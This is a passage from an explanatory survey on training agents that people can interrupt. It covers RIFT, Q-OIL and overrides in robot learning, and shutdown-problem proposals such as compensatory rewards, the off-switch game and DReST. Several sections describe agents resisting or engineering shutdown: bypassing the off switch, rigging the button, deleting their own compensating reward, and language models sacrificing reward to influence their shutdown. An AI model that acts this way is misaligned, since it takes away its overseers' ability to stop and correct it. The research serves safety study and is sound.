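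A rule that always chooses landing would be wrong for a lander whose job was to film the ground from the air. The emergency stops could not show which job the lander had, since a supervisor might use the same stops for landing and for filming.

RLIF's underlying algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, which helps it explore. Among policies that avoid interruptions equally well, this bonus favours the most random ones, although it wasn't designed to break ties. A lander high in the air can fire its engines in many ways without being interrupted, while near the ground only a few choices are safe. This probably explains why RLIF's lander stayed in the air. RLIF's policies also varied a lot from one training run to the next.

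### Staying close to what the agent already knew

Since the interruptions can't settle the matter, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. Pronovost and colleagues take it from what the agent could already do, its prior policy. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ × [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))],

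where π₀ is the prior policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. The weight ω sets how much a departure from the prior policy costs compared with a stop.

In practice, the training goes like this:

1. The teacher obtains a prior policy, for instance by behaviour cloning from a few demonstrations.
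2. The agent acts until the run finishes or the supervisor stops it. The software records a reward of −1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 for any other step, and it treats the stop as a cut-off.
3. The agent learns an adjustment to the prior policy from all the data collected so far. The update needs only the probabilities in π₀, not the reward that the people who gave the demonstrations had in mind.
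4. The agent returns to step 2 with its new policy, until the supervisor rarely has to step in.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. The probability of each action is proportional to

π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / ω),

where Q counts the later costs of stops and of departures from the prior policy, as well as the immediate cost of a stop. For their lander, Pronovost and colleagues set ω to 0.001. An action that is certain to cause a stop then has its probability multiplied by about exp(−1000), which is practically zero. Actions that avoid stops keep roughly the order that the prior policy gave them.

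Suppose the simple lander learned from clumsy demonstrations and usually crashes, because it drops 60% of the time, descends gently 30% and hovers 10%. RIFT eliminates the drop and leaves the lander descending gently about 89% of the time and hovering about 11%. The ratio of descending to hovering rises above the original three to one because a lander that hovers has to depart from its prior policy again on the next step, while one that lands is finished. The lander needed both the demonstrations, to learn that it should land, and the interruptions, to learn that dropping was the wrong way to do it.

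Pronovost and colleagues also proved that the best policy under this kind of objective has a lower intervention rate than the prior policy, or the same rate if the prior policy's was already as low as possible. RLIF lacks this guarantee because too large a bonus for randomness can make the agent cause more interruptions than before.

### The Lunar Lander results

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task. The expert, a policy trained on the true reward, stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than the expert's by more than a set margin. Pronovost and colleagues then made the stops late or unreliable. They measured how often each trained policy succeeded without a supervisor.

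| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Supervisor stops 99% of good runs by mistake | 0.59 | 0.61 |

When the lander is stopped 32 steps after its mistake, training attributes the stop to whatever the lander is doing by then. This severely harms RLIF because it has no other information about the task. RIFT can still rely on its prior policy.

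The exception is the last row, where nearly every good run ends in a mistaken stop and RIFT does no better than RLIF, given the uncertainty in both figures.

RIFT did more than copy its prior policy. In one test, the supervisor's speed rule was so strict that it would have stopped even the expert's landings. The lander learned to approach more slowly than in any demonstration, and to circle back and try again if it missed. Under a rule that covered only horizontal movement, however, it sometimes crashed, because hitting the ground didn't violate the rule.

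RIFT often worked nearly as well when ω was ten times too large or too small. The prior policy matters more. If it picks actions completely at random, RIFT's objective becomes the same as RLIF's. Pronovost and colleagues also built a prior policy by training an agent only to avoid stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, but RIFT could not improve it noticeably, because it contained no information beyond what the agent could already learn from the stops.

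The proof about tie-breaking applies to RIFT as well. For example, a prior policy learned from landings would be a bad guide for a lander that was supposed to hover. A teacher who uses RIFT assumes that the demonstrations showed roughly the right task, which seems much safer than leaving the choice to chance.

The larger doubt is about the supervisor, because no people took part in these experiments. The simulated expert could compare the exact values of two actions at every step, which nobody supervising a real robot can do.

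### When real people step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do instead. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. Each person supervised each task once, giving 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action.

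The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had stopped making progress. All eight participants watched this for a while before stepping in.

Their corrections helped but were often flawed. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. After a person's corrective action, the goal was on average 3.2 times as many steps away as after the best available action. The ratio was 1.9 in full demonstrations, where people controlled the robot from the start. Rescuing a robot from an awkward position is probably harder than doing the task from the beginning.

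Some of the disagreement may have been about strategy. A person might reach for an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right, so the correction would interfere with a plan that would have worked. The figures also depend on the reference policy's value estimates, which may be less accurate in positions the policy rarely visits.

These findings suggest that the usual simulated experts don't interrupt the way people do. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether a rule based on how bad the current action is, as in the RLIF experiments, could predict when real people would step in. Only 11% of the interruptions it predicted happened, and it caught 45% of the real ones. A rule based on recent progress did better, at 17.5% and 61%, but most of the interruptions it predicted still didn't happen. Both rules beat random guessing, which scored about 8% on each measure.

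People who step in when progress stalls would not let the lander hover forever, so their interruptions would rule out the hovering policy that RLIF learned. In that respect, real people may be more informative than an emergency stop that reacts only to speed. But they also step in late, after a long stretch of actions that were no worse than usual, and late stops hurt RLIF most.

In another test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 allowed for the other. Both methods had earlier succeeded on real robots, but with different tasks, people and amounts of practice, so the results don't contradict each other. The test shows that neither method can be relied on to learn quickly from every supervisor.

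### Rewarding the robot for being corrected

Teegavarapu and colleagues responded with Q-OIL, a method that treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for every step that a person controls, on top of the reward for completing the task. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try similar actions itself. As it improves and people intervene less, fewer of the steps it learns from carry a bonus, so the task reward gradually becomes the main influence on what it learns.

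A bonus for interruptions sounds dangerous, because the agent might learn to cause them. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step and a person takes over for 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses add up to

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 0.88,

almost as much as the reward of 1 for completing the task. An ordinary critic would pass this value back to the steps before the takeover, which are the ones where the robot was stuck. The robot would learn that getting stuck is nearly as good as succeeding.

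Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first critic, so the bonus can't spread back to earlier states. The policy learns from the second critic. In a small grid world, a robot with a single critic overvalued every place it had visited and got stuck, while one with two critics reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, larger bonuses made the single-critic version worse and barely affected the two-critic version.

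The design removes the robot's main incentive to reach positions where people took over by changing the value of the next state, as virtual Sarsa does. The robot can still be drawn to those positions if the neural network fails to distinguish them from others that look similar.

With four real supervisors, Q-OIL did better than the other methods and needed fewer interruptions. It also improved a large pretrained robot policy. When putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the robot succeeded in 50% of attempts, while a version without the bonus picked up the bottle but never finished the task. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 7 out of 10 attempts, compared with 3 out of 10. These tests are small, but the results make sense if people's corrections are useful as directions but poor as examples to copy.

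### Overrides that last too long

Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over and finishing the task for the robot. Long overrides that end in success make HIL-SERL overestimate the value of the states along the way, especially early in training, and learning can become unstable. The likely reason is that the recorded successes from these states happened only while a skilled person was in control. The critic has to estimate how well the robot would do from the same states, and its estimates are too high. They found that the robot learned faster when people made brief, specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

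Long overrides cause a different problem in imitation learning. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as folding towels and packing boxes, using the segments in which an operator was in control. They point out that an operator who decides manually when to return control may keep it after the robot has recovered. If a correction takes five seconds and the operator keeps control for another five, half of the new examples show the robot something it could already do.

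The system decides when to switch control between the policy and the operator. It stores successful runs and compares them with the current camera images and the policy's next proposed action. If two proposals in a row look unfamiliar, the operator takes over. The policy keeps making proposals in the background while the operator works, and it gets control back once two in a row look familiar.

| Training data, averaged over seven tasks | Success | Extra operator time per task |
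|---|---|---|
| Original 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Two rounds of manual overrides | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds of automatic overrides | 80.0% | 123 s |

Overrides of either kind taught the robot more than extra demonstrations did, and took much less time. DAgger's theory would predict this, because the operator spent that time on situations the robot itself got into.

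Tang and Zhi attribute the gap between manual and automatic overrides to the wasted seconds at the end. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, though, because the automatic system also chose when each override began. Manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks, and each task's success rate comes from only 25 attempts. Keeping overrides short seems reasonable, but it's uncertain how much of the improvement comes from that.

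*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the operator's work with software. It builds on HIL-SERL by adding a scheduler that learns to choose among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and a program written for the task. Each use of the last two slightly reduces the scheduler's reward, which encourages it to return control when the robot can manage alone. A person can still take over for safety.

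In tests on five real tasks, the robot succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled it for 0.8% of the training steps instead of 54%. However, the robot still needed as much help, since people and automatic controllers together were in control for 56% of the steps. The help also depended on someone writing a good program. In the two tasks tested without it, the success rate fell to zero.

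With so much assistance, a run can succeed even if the robot's own policy is poor, and a scheduler that relies on the assistance would never detect that the policy had improved. Lin and colleagues therefore make the robot work alone for short periods during training. These periods get longer if the robot keeps making progress and shorter if it strays too far from the demonstrated path or triggers a safety stop. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

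## Agents that plan ahead and know they may be interrupted

Agents trained with Q-learning or Sarsa learn about interruptions by experiencing them. An agent that plans uses a model of the world to predict where its actions will lead, so it can predict an interruption that has never happened to it. If the warehouse robot has a weather forecast and a model of what the staff do when it rains, it can calculate on its first morning that half its trips will earn nothing. Changing how it updates its Q-values after an interruption would not affect that calculation.

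*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that plan ahead and know they may be interrupted. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

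Thorstad thinks preferences can be more flexible than this. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. Perhaps an agent could likewise prefer to continue but still prefer to stop when asked. Most proposals below instead try to remove the agent's preference between stopping and continuing, or to make the agent value the person's decision.

### Paying the agent for a stop

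Armstrong's compensatory rewards make up for the expected reward an agent loses when somebody stops it. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1.0 if it continues and 0.2 if somebody stops it. An extra reward of 0.8 at the stop makes both outcomes worth 1.0, so the agent has no reason to avoid a stop or to seek one.

A fixed payment soon goes wrong. If the agent's prospects improve to 2.0, a stop with the payment still brings only 1.0, and the agent has a reason to avoid it again. Soares and colleagues therefore make the payment depend on the action a that the agent has just taken:

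payment(a) = E[U_N | no stop, a] − E[U_S | stop, a]

Here U_N measures how well the agent does its normal task, U_S measures how well it shuts down, and E is the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss. The second subtracts the value it will get after the stop anyway, so that it doesn't gain by stopping.

They proved that this agent would not give up any U_N just to change the probability of a stop. It also shuts down properly when the stop comes, because its actions can no longer change the compensating term and only U_S is left to maximise. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press the button.

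The safe version of Sarsa works in the same way. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) showed that adding a compensating reward to ordinary Sarsa makes it learn as if the interruption had not changed its next action. In the earlier example with two states, an interruption lowered Sarsa's target from 2 to 1.5. The compensating reward is γ times the difference between the two Q-values in the next state, or 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which brings the target back to 2. For Q-learning, the compensating reward is always zero because the target does not depend on the agent's next action.

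### Why the agent doesn't save its work

Now suppose the agent can save its work before a possible stop. Saving lowers the value of continuing by 0.01 but raises the value after a stop from 0.2 to 0.5.

| | Value if it continues | Value after a stop | Payment | Stop with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't save | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Saves | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Saving reduces the payment from 0.80 to 0.49, which cancels the whole benefit of saving. The agent would end up 0.01 worse off, so it doesn't save, even if a stop is very likely. Without the payment, it would save whenever the chance of a stop was above about 3%.

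If the teacher left the payment at 0.80, an agent that had saved its work would get 1.30 from being stopped and 0.99 from continuing, so it would prefer to be stopped. The teacher therefore has to lower the payment to keep the agent indifferent.

Soares and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which an agent writes the software for heavy construction machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses its shutdown button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. The researchers conclude that this problem is fairly central to the method and harder to fix than the others they found.

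Sometimes the teacher wants the agent not to prepare for a change. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It can judge ages only roughly, and people check its decisions 1% of the time. If it gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, it earns a reward of about 0.50 per customer. If it gives one to everybody, it earns 0.99, because it sells more drinks. Adjusting the robot's reward when it changes jobs removes the incentive to give everybody a wristband, because the adjustment cancels whatever it gained by preparing to sell drinks. The same method also removes the incentive for useful preparation, such as saving work.

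The version in Soares and colleagues' paper has another flaw, which they call "managing the news". Suppose the agent will get a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward when the agent isn't stopped rises to 10. The reward it gets for being stopped rises to match, so the agent builds the arm.

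Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the payment from everything the agent has observed by the time of the change. If the coin has already landed tails, the expected value of continuing is 0, so the arm gains nothing. This seems to fix the coin example, but it doesn't make the agent save its work, because they still deduct whatever the agent will get afterwards from the payment.

An indifferent agent also has little reason to preserve the compensatory reward because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, it would expect to lose nothing by deleting that reward from its own software. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value after the change when calculating the reward. If the deduction is 1% smaller, a stop in the first example is worth 1.002 instead of 1.0. The agent then has a reason to keep the reward, but also a slight reason to cause a stop.

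*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a tiny benefit can determine whether an agent lets itself be stopped. In one version of indifference, the agent receives the compensating reward only if it enters a situation where somebody can press the button. It allows the stop if avoiding that situation would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the stop if it can gain a little reward by using the button's parts for something else.

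### Treating a stop as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models an agent whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

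0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If the person knows which case applies and chooses correctly, waiting is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The agent therefore gains 0.4 by leaving its off switch alone. It doesn't need compensation for being stopped, because it can infer from a stop that the action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by waiting for a person who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

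The gain from waiting depends on the connection between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 0.2. The rain is likewise unrelated to the value of the warehouse robot's trips. If the robot took each rescue as evidence about that value, it would wrongly conclude that nobody wanted the boxes, so the agent still needs to know why the person stopped it.

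### People who make mistakes

Suppose the person makes the right decision with probability q in both cases. Waiting is then worth

0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4,

which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will wait only for a person who is right more than 99% of the time. In this simple example, the agent defers only to people it expects to judge better than it does.

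Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The agent then has more reason to wait the more uncertain it is and the more strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the agent holds, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

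Making an agent less sure than its evidence warrants, so that it always waits, also makes it choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the agent has more actions to choose from. They also warn that the result assumes the switch is the agent's only source of information. If there are other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

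Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent may misunderstand even a sensible person's answer. In one example, an assistant called Rob wants to book a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 because Alice would turn down a bad booking. But if Rob sometimes mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, an error rate of little more than 1% is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

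Neth also questions whether every agent would want the information. The standard proof that free information can't hurt assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so real agents will only approximate it. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcomes may also prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Designers could choose not to build such cautious agents, but Neth sees that as a real drawback, because many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistants to be too.

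### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has a program that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

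| Operating system | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the highest average the person can get is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1, by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

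The assistant could address this by telling the person which program it has. Garber and colleagues proved that if an agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. But they also found cases in which giving the person more information, or letting the agent and the person exchange a limited amount, made the agent defer less often. This problem matters more for capable agents, which may observe far more than they can explain.

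### Agents with the wrong model

Carey objects that people need an off switch most when something is wrong with the agent, and the fault may be in the part that interprets the instruction to stop. In one example, an agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of all cases, the action it favours has a true value of −50 to the person, but a faulty agent values it at 54. The faulty agent can correctly infer from a shutdown instruction which case it is in and still carry on, because it believes the action is good in either case.

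This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game. Since the most anyone can gain in a game is 2, no instructions from the person can make the average positive. If the designer instead hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But an agent that knows about the hard-coding will avoid the button if it can reach its goal by another route.

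Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work. A designer could try to include more possible errors in the agent's uncertainty, but Carey thinks that covering everything that might matter is computationally hopeless. Carey instead recommends, and considers feasible, giving the agent a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and a slight incentive to keep it. That seems the safer choice because only one small part has to be free of errors. The off-switch game is still useful for an agent that works properly and needs to learn when people disagree with it.

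### Training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs

In response to his own theorem, Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths but still prefers a good run to a bad run of the same length. This pattern is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a run. Since a stop mainly makes a run shorter, the hope is that such an agent won't give anything up to prevent a stop.

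Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train for this by changing the reward. Their method, DReST, groups runs into series and reduces the reward when the agent repeats a run length within a series. Suppose a series has two runs, a perfect run earns 1 whatever its length, and a second run of the same length earns half. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it can't remember what it did in the first run, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. The lengths then differ half the time, and its average is

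0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75.

The agent still earns more reward by doing the task well, whichever length it gets. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* counts a random choice between two lengths as a lack of preference, so the best policy under this reward satisfies POST.

The first experiments used simple grid worlds. Thornley and colleagues measured how well an agent pursues its goal for each run length (usefulness) and how evenly it chooses between lengths (neutrality), and found that their agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

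In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) then tested DReST on larger neural networks and language models. On test tasks, agents trained with DReST were 11% more useful than ordinary agents when both used PPO, and 18% more when both used A2C. A fine-tuned language model reached the maximum score for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality.

In a harder test, which differed from their training, the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown would happen. According to the researchers' summary, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, training roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's fell to 0.30 from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23 from 0.42. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts. Afterwards, that was true of 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

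That is a large improvement, but a model that still gives something up to influence its shutdown 30% of the time is not reliably neutral. Choosing at random between options that require no sacrifice is also easier than refusing to make a sacrifice for influence, and only the refusal protects the off switch. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. The gains in usefulness are evidence against this claim for small tasks, but they don't settle it for agents that do long and complicated work.

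POST doesn't determine whether the agent saves its work either. Saving makes a short run better and a long run slightly worse, and POST doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so the designer has to add a rule for that.

### A theorem for a universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong asked whether even an ideal planner could be safely interruptible. The best-known ideal planner is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer program could produce and plans the best response. No computer could run it. AIXI didn't suit their purpose because, without extra exploration, it may never learn to act well.

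They turned to an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which is also too demanding for any computer to run. It has a fixed list of possible worlds, assumes that the first one consistent with its experience is real, and follows the best plan for that world. Now and then it acts at random for about log t steps, where t is the number of steps so far, so these bursts slowly get longer.

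Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent and had the agent keep to one plan between them. They proved that this agent has the weaker form of safe interruptibility, in which mistakes may continue but must become rare. The proof covers every world that is computable and deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same results. An interruption requested at step t must take effect with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

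The agent has no reason to plan around interruptions, because its models only predict what follows from an action, and an interruption changes which action it takes. But interruptions could still stop it from noticing that its model is wrong. If the wrong model causes a loss above some fixed size, then either the best plan for the real world or the best plan for the world the model describes will expose the error within a limited number of steps. Sooner or later, a burst of random actions will follow the plan that exposes the error without being interrupted, and the agent will discard the model.

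"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. After a million steps, about 7% of requested interruptions still fail. At that rate, if exposing an error takes ten steps and somebody requests an interruption at every one, the chance that all ten requests fail is about 4 in a trillion. Even then, the agent exposes the error only if it also happens to choose the right actions.

Unlike the proof for Q-learning, this one also covers worlds with permanent mistakes. But if a robot has wrecked itself by driving off the loading dock, the proof guarantees only that it will do as well as a wrecked robot can.

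The theorem shows that planning ahead doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. It is less reassuring about a real planner that models its own hardware. Such an agent could predict that a signal from the button will change its next action. Unless its designers keep that prediction out of its plans, the agent is again in the situation that Thornley's theorem describes.

### Interruptions announced in advance

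At the end of their paper, Orseau and Armstrong describe a case that their method doesn't cover. Suppose people switch the agent off for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or warn it that they will stop it at a particular time. They want the agent to accept the stop and also to arrange its work so that the stop does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

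An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it would set off for a distant box at 1.55 a.m. The agent with compensatory rewards would do the same, because the compensation cancels the benefit of being back in time. Both have learned to ignore something the teacher wants them to take into account, much as Q-learning ignored the effects of the whisky.

If the agent can't affect the timetable, the teacher can treat the shutdown as part of the task, as with the warehouse's closing time, and give the agent a clock. An ordinary planner that is certain to be switched off will then save its work, because saving is worth 0.5 and not saving is worth 0.2. But if it can tamper with the clock, it has an incentive to avoid the shutdown, because staying on is worth 1.0.

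Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods might help here. It bases the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, which the agent can't change. In the concert example, the reward for selling a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's age. For a nightly shutdown, the default could be to leave the clock alone. If the shutdown would then have come at 2 a.m., the agent gets no reward for work done after 2 a.m., even if it has tampered with the clock. It therefore has no reason to delay the shutdown, though it still has a reason to save its work beforehand.

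This method needs a good model of what would have happened, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that it isn't suitable if people want to control the agent through the actual event. It may suit a fixed timetable, but an operator who decides to stop the agent early would need a different method.

The teacher can also reward the preparation directly. Suppose the agent with compensatory rewards gets an extra 0.02 for saving its work, whether or not a stop follows. Saving is then worth 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 if the agent continues, and 0.50 + 0.49 + 0.02 = 1.01 if somebody stops it, compared with 1.00 for not saving. The agent saves and is still indifferent to the stop. But the teacher has to think of every useful preparation beforehand. A robot that is rewarded for saving its work may still leave a crate in the doorway if it gets no reward for moving it.

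## Handing control back after an interruption

An agent that never avoids or resists an interruption can still fail soon after it gets control back. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on overseeing groups of AI agents, recommends that anyone who builds a way to stop an agent also build a procedure for resuming safely, in case the stop was unwarranted.

Control engineers met a simpler version of this problem when they switched industrial machines from manual to automatic control. For example, a cruise control set to 100 km/h might increase its throttle command the longer the car stays below that speed. If the controller keeps running in the background while the driver takes over and holds 80 km/h through roadworks, its throttle command keeps rising, and the car lurches forward when the driver hands back control. *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*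 (Yamé and Kinnaert, 2007) attributes such jolts to the waiting controller's internal state, which has developed without any connection to what the machine was doing. The paper's remedy is to feed every waiting controller the command that the machine actually received.

This works because engineers know the equations of those controllers and can calculate the correct internal state, but nobody knows the correct hidden state for a trained neural network.

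### How an override alters the memory

Conrad and colleagues simulate an aircraft that flies at 1.5 metres per second in a square 20 metres wide, which it shares with ten other aircraft. It chooses a turn every tenth of a second. An override of 20 steps therefore lasts two seconds, in which the aircraft flies three metres and can turn by up to 120 degrees.

Suppose the destination was 30 degrees to the left when the network last received a reading, and a supervisor then turns the aircraft 60 degrees left to avoid traffic. The destination is now roughly 30 degrees to the right, and the next reading may be up to 40 steps away. The network can steer well after handback only if its hidden state accounts for a turn that the network did not choose.

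The standard network has some of the information it needs, because its observations include the aircraft's last two turns, whoever made them. The old engineering remedy is therefore already partly in place, but the observations don't include who made the turns. A sharp left turn in normal flight is the network's own response to the traffic, while one made during an override is the supervisor's response and may be based on information the network lacks.

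After handback, the altered hidden state leads to different commands, which change the aircraft's route. The new route produces different observations, which alter the hidden state again. Conrad and colleagues tested this by giving the networks from an interrupted flight and its uninterrupted twin the same observations after handback. The difference between their hidden states steadily shrank, but it shrank much less in the actual flights, where each network received observations from its own route.

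They also looked at where the difference in commands came from. Their network is an LSTM, a common recurrent network that carries a set of numbers called the cell state from one step to the next:

new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new content

The gates are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content stays and how much new content enters. The old content kept in the cell contributed most to the difference in commands. Conrad and colleagues present the feedback loop as a hypothesis, and these two results fit it well.

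### What the hidden state still contains

In the main experiment, Conrad and colleagues flew 500 matched pairs for each setting, with overrides of 10 or 20 steps that began at step 100 or 140. To find out what the overrides did to the memory, they used probes, which are linear formulas that estimate a fact, such as the aircraft's position, from the hidden state. They fitted the probes on 250 uninterrupted flights and tested them on 250 others. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

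In uninterrupted flights, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the aircraft's current position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest traffic. They could also recover past values of both quantities, scoring 0.72 to 0.84 for ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for thirty steps earlier.

Overrides lowered the scores, and the drop was still there 15 to 60 steps after handback. It was generally largest for facts about the past and for the network's own next action, and smaller for facts about the present. That makes sense, because new observations can restore the network's information about the present but not about the past. A lower score could also mean that the network had stored the same information in a different form. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could, and most of the drop remained.

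Larger drops in probe scores went along with worse flying. Conrad and colleagues count a mission as lost if the interrupted flight fails and its twin succeeds. Missions were lost in 39% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest drop and 54% in the quarter with the largest. The link held after they controlled for how far the override had moved and turned the aircraft and how close the nearest traffic was.

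Probes still can't show whether the network uses what they find. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested a robot that has to return a block to the tray it came from. They gave the robot two memories of where the block had started and kept everything else it could observe the same. Changing the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs, but the robot reliably chose the right tray in only 20.

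### Moving an interrupted memory into an undisturbed flight

Conrad and colleagues therefore copied the network's memory at the moment of handback from the interrupted flight into its undisturbed twin, which kept its own position and view of the traffic. The rate of later collisions rose by 4.6%. The 4.6% is probably in percentage points, since their measure counts only collisions that the undisturbed flight avoided. Interrupted flights in the main experiment had a rate of 15%, so the memory might account for around a third of the harm, though the overrides in the two experiments began at different times.

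However, the 4.6% is not clear evidence of damage, because the transplanted memory comes from an aircraft that a supervisor has just steered somewhere else. Even if the memory described that aircraft's situation perfectly, it would be wrong about the twin's.

Zhang and colleagues show how much a mismatch of this kind can matter. When they rebuilt a robot's memory from its own history, two policies succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 attempts, so the operation itself did almost no harm. When they instead used the memory of a run in which the block belonged elsewhere, both policies failed all 48 attempts, and the robot went for the other run's target every time. Since a memory can cause failure only because it belongs to another run, the aircraft transplant is good evidence that the contents of memory affect collisions, but weaker evidence that the override had damaged those contents.

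### Longer overrides do more harm

Conrad and colleagues also compared several short overrides with one long one.

| Overrides in the flight | Total steps | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |

Three overrides of 10 steps did less harm than one of 20, although they took up 30 steps in total. The length of the longest override seems to matter more than the total length. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the network partly recovers whenever it flies on its own for a while.

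The loss rates in this table are higher than in the main experiment, where a 20-step override lost at most 30% of missions, so only the comparison between rows is informative. Part of the pattern may have a physical cause, because a long override can carry the aircraft further off course than several short ones.

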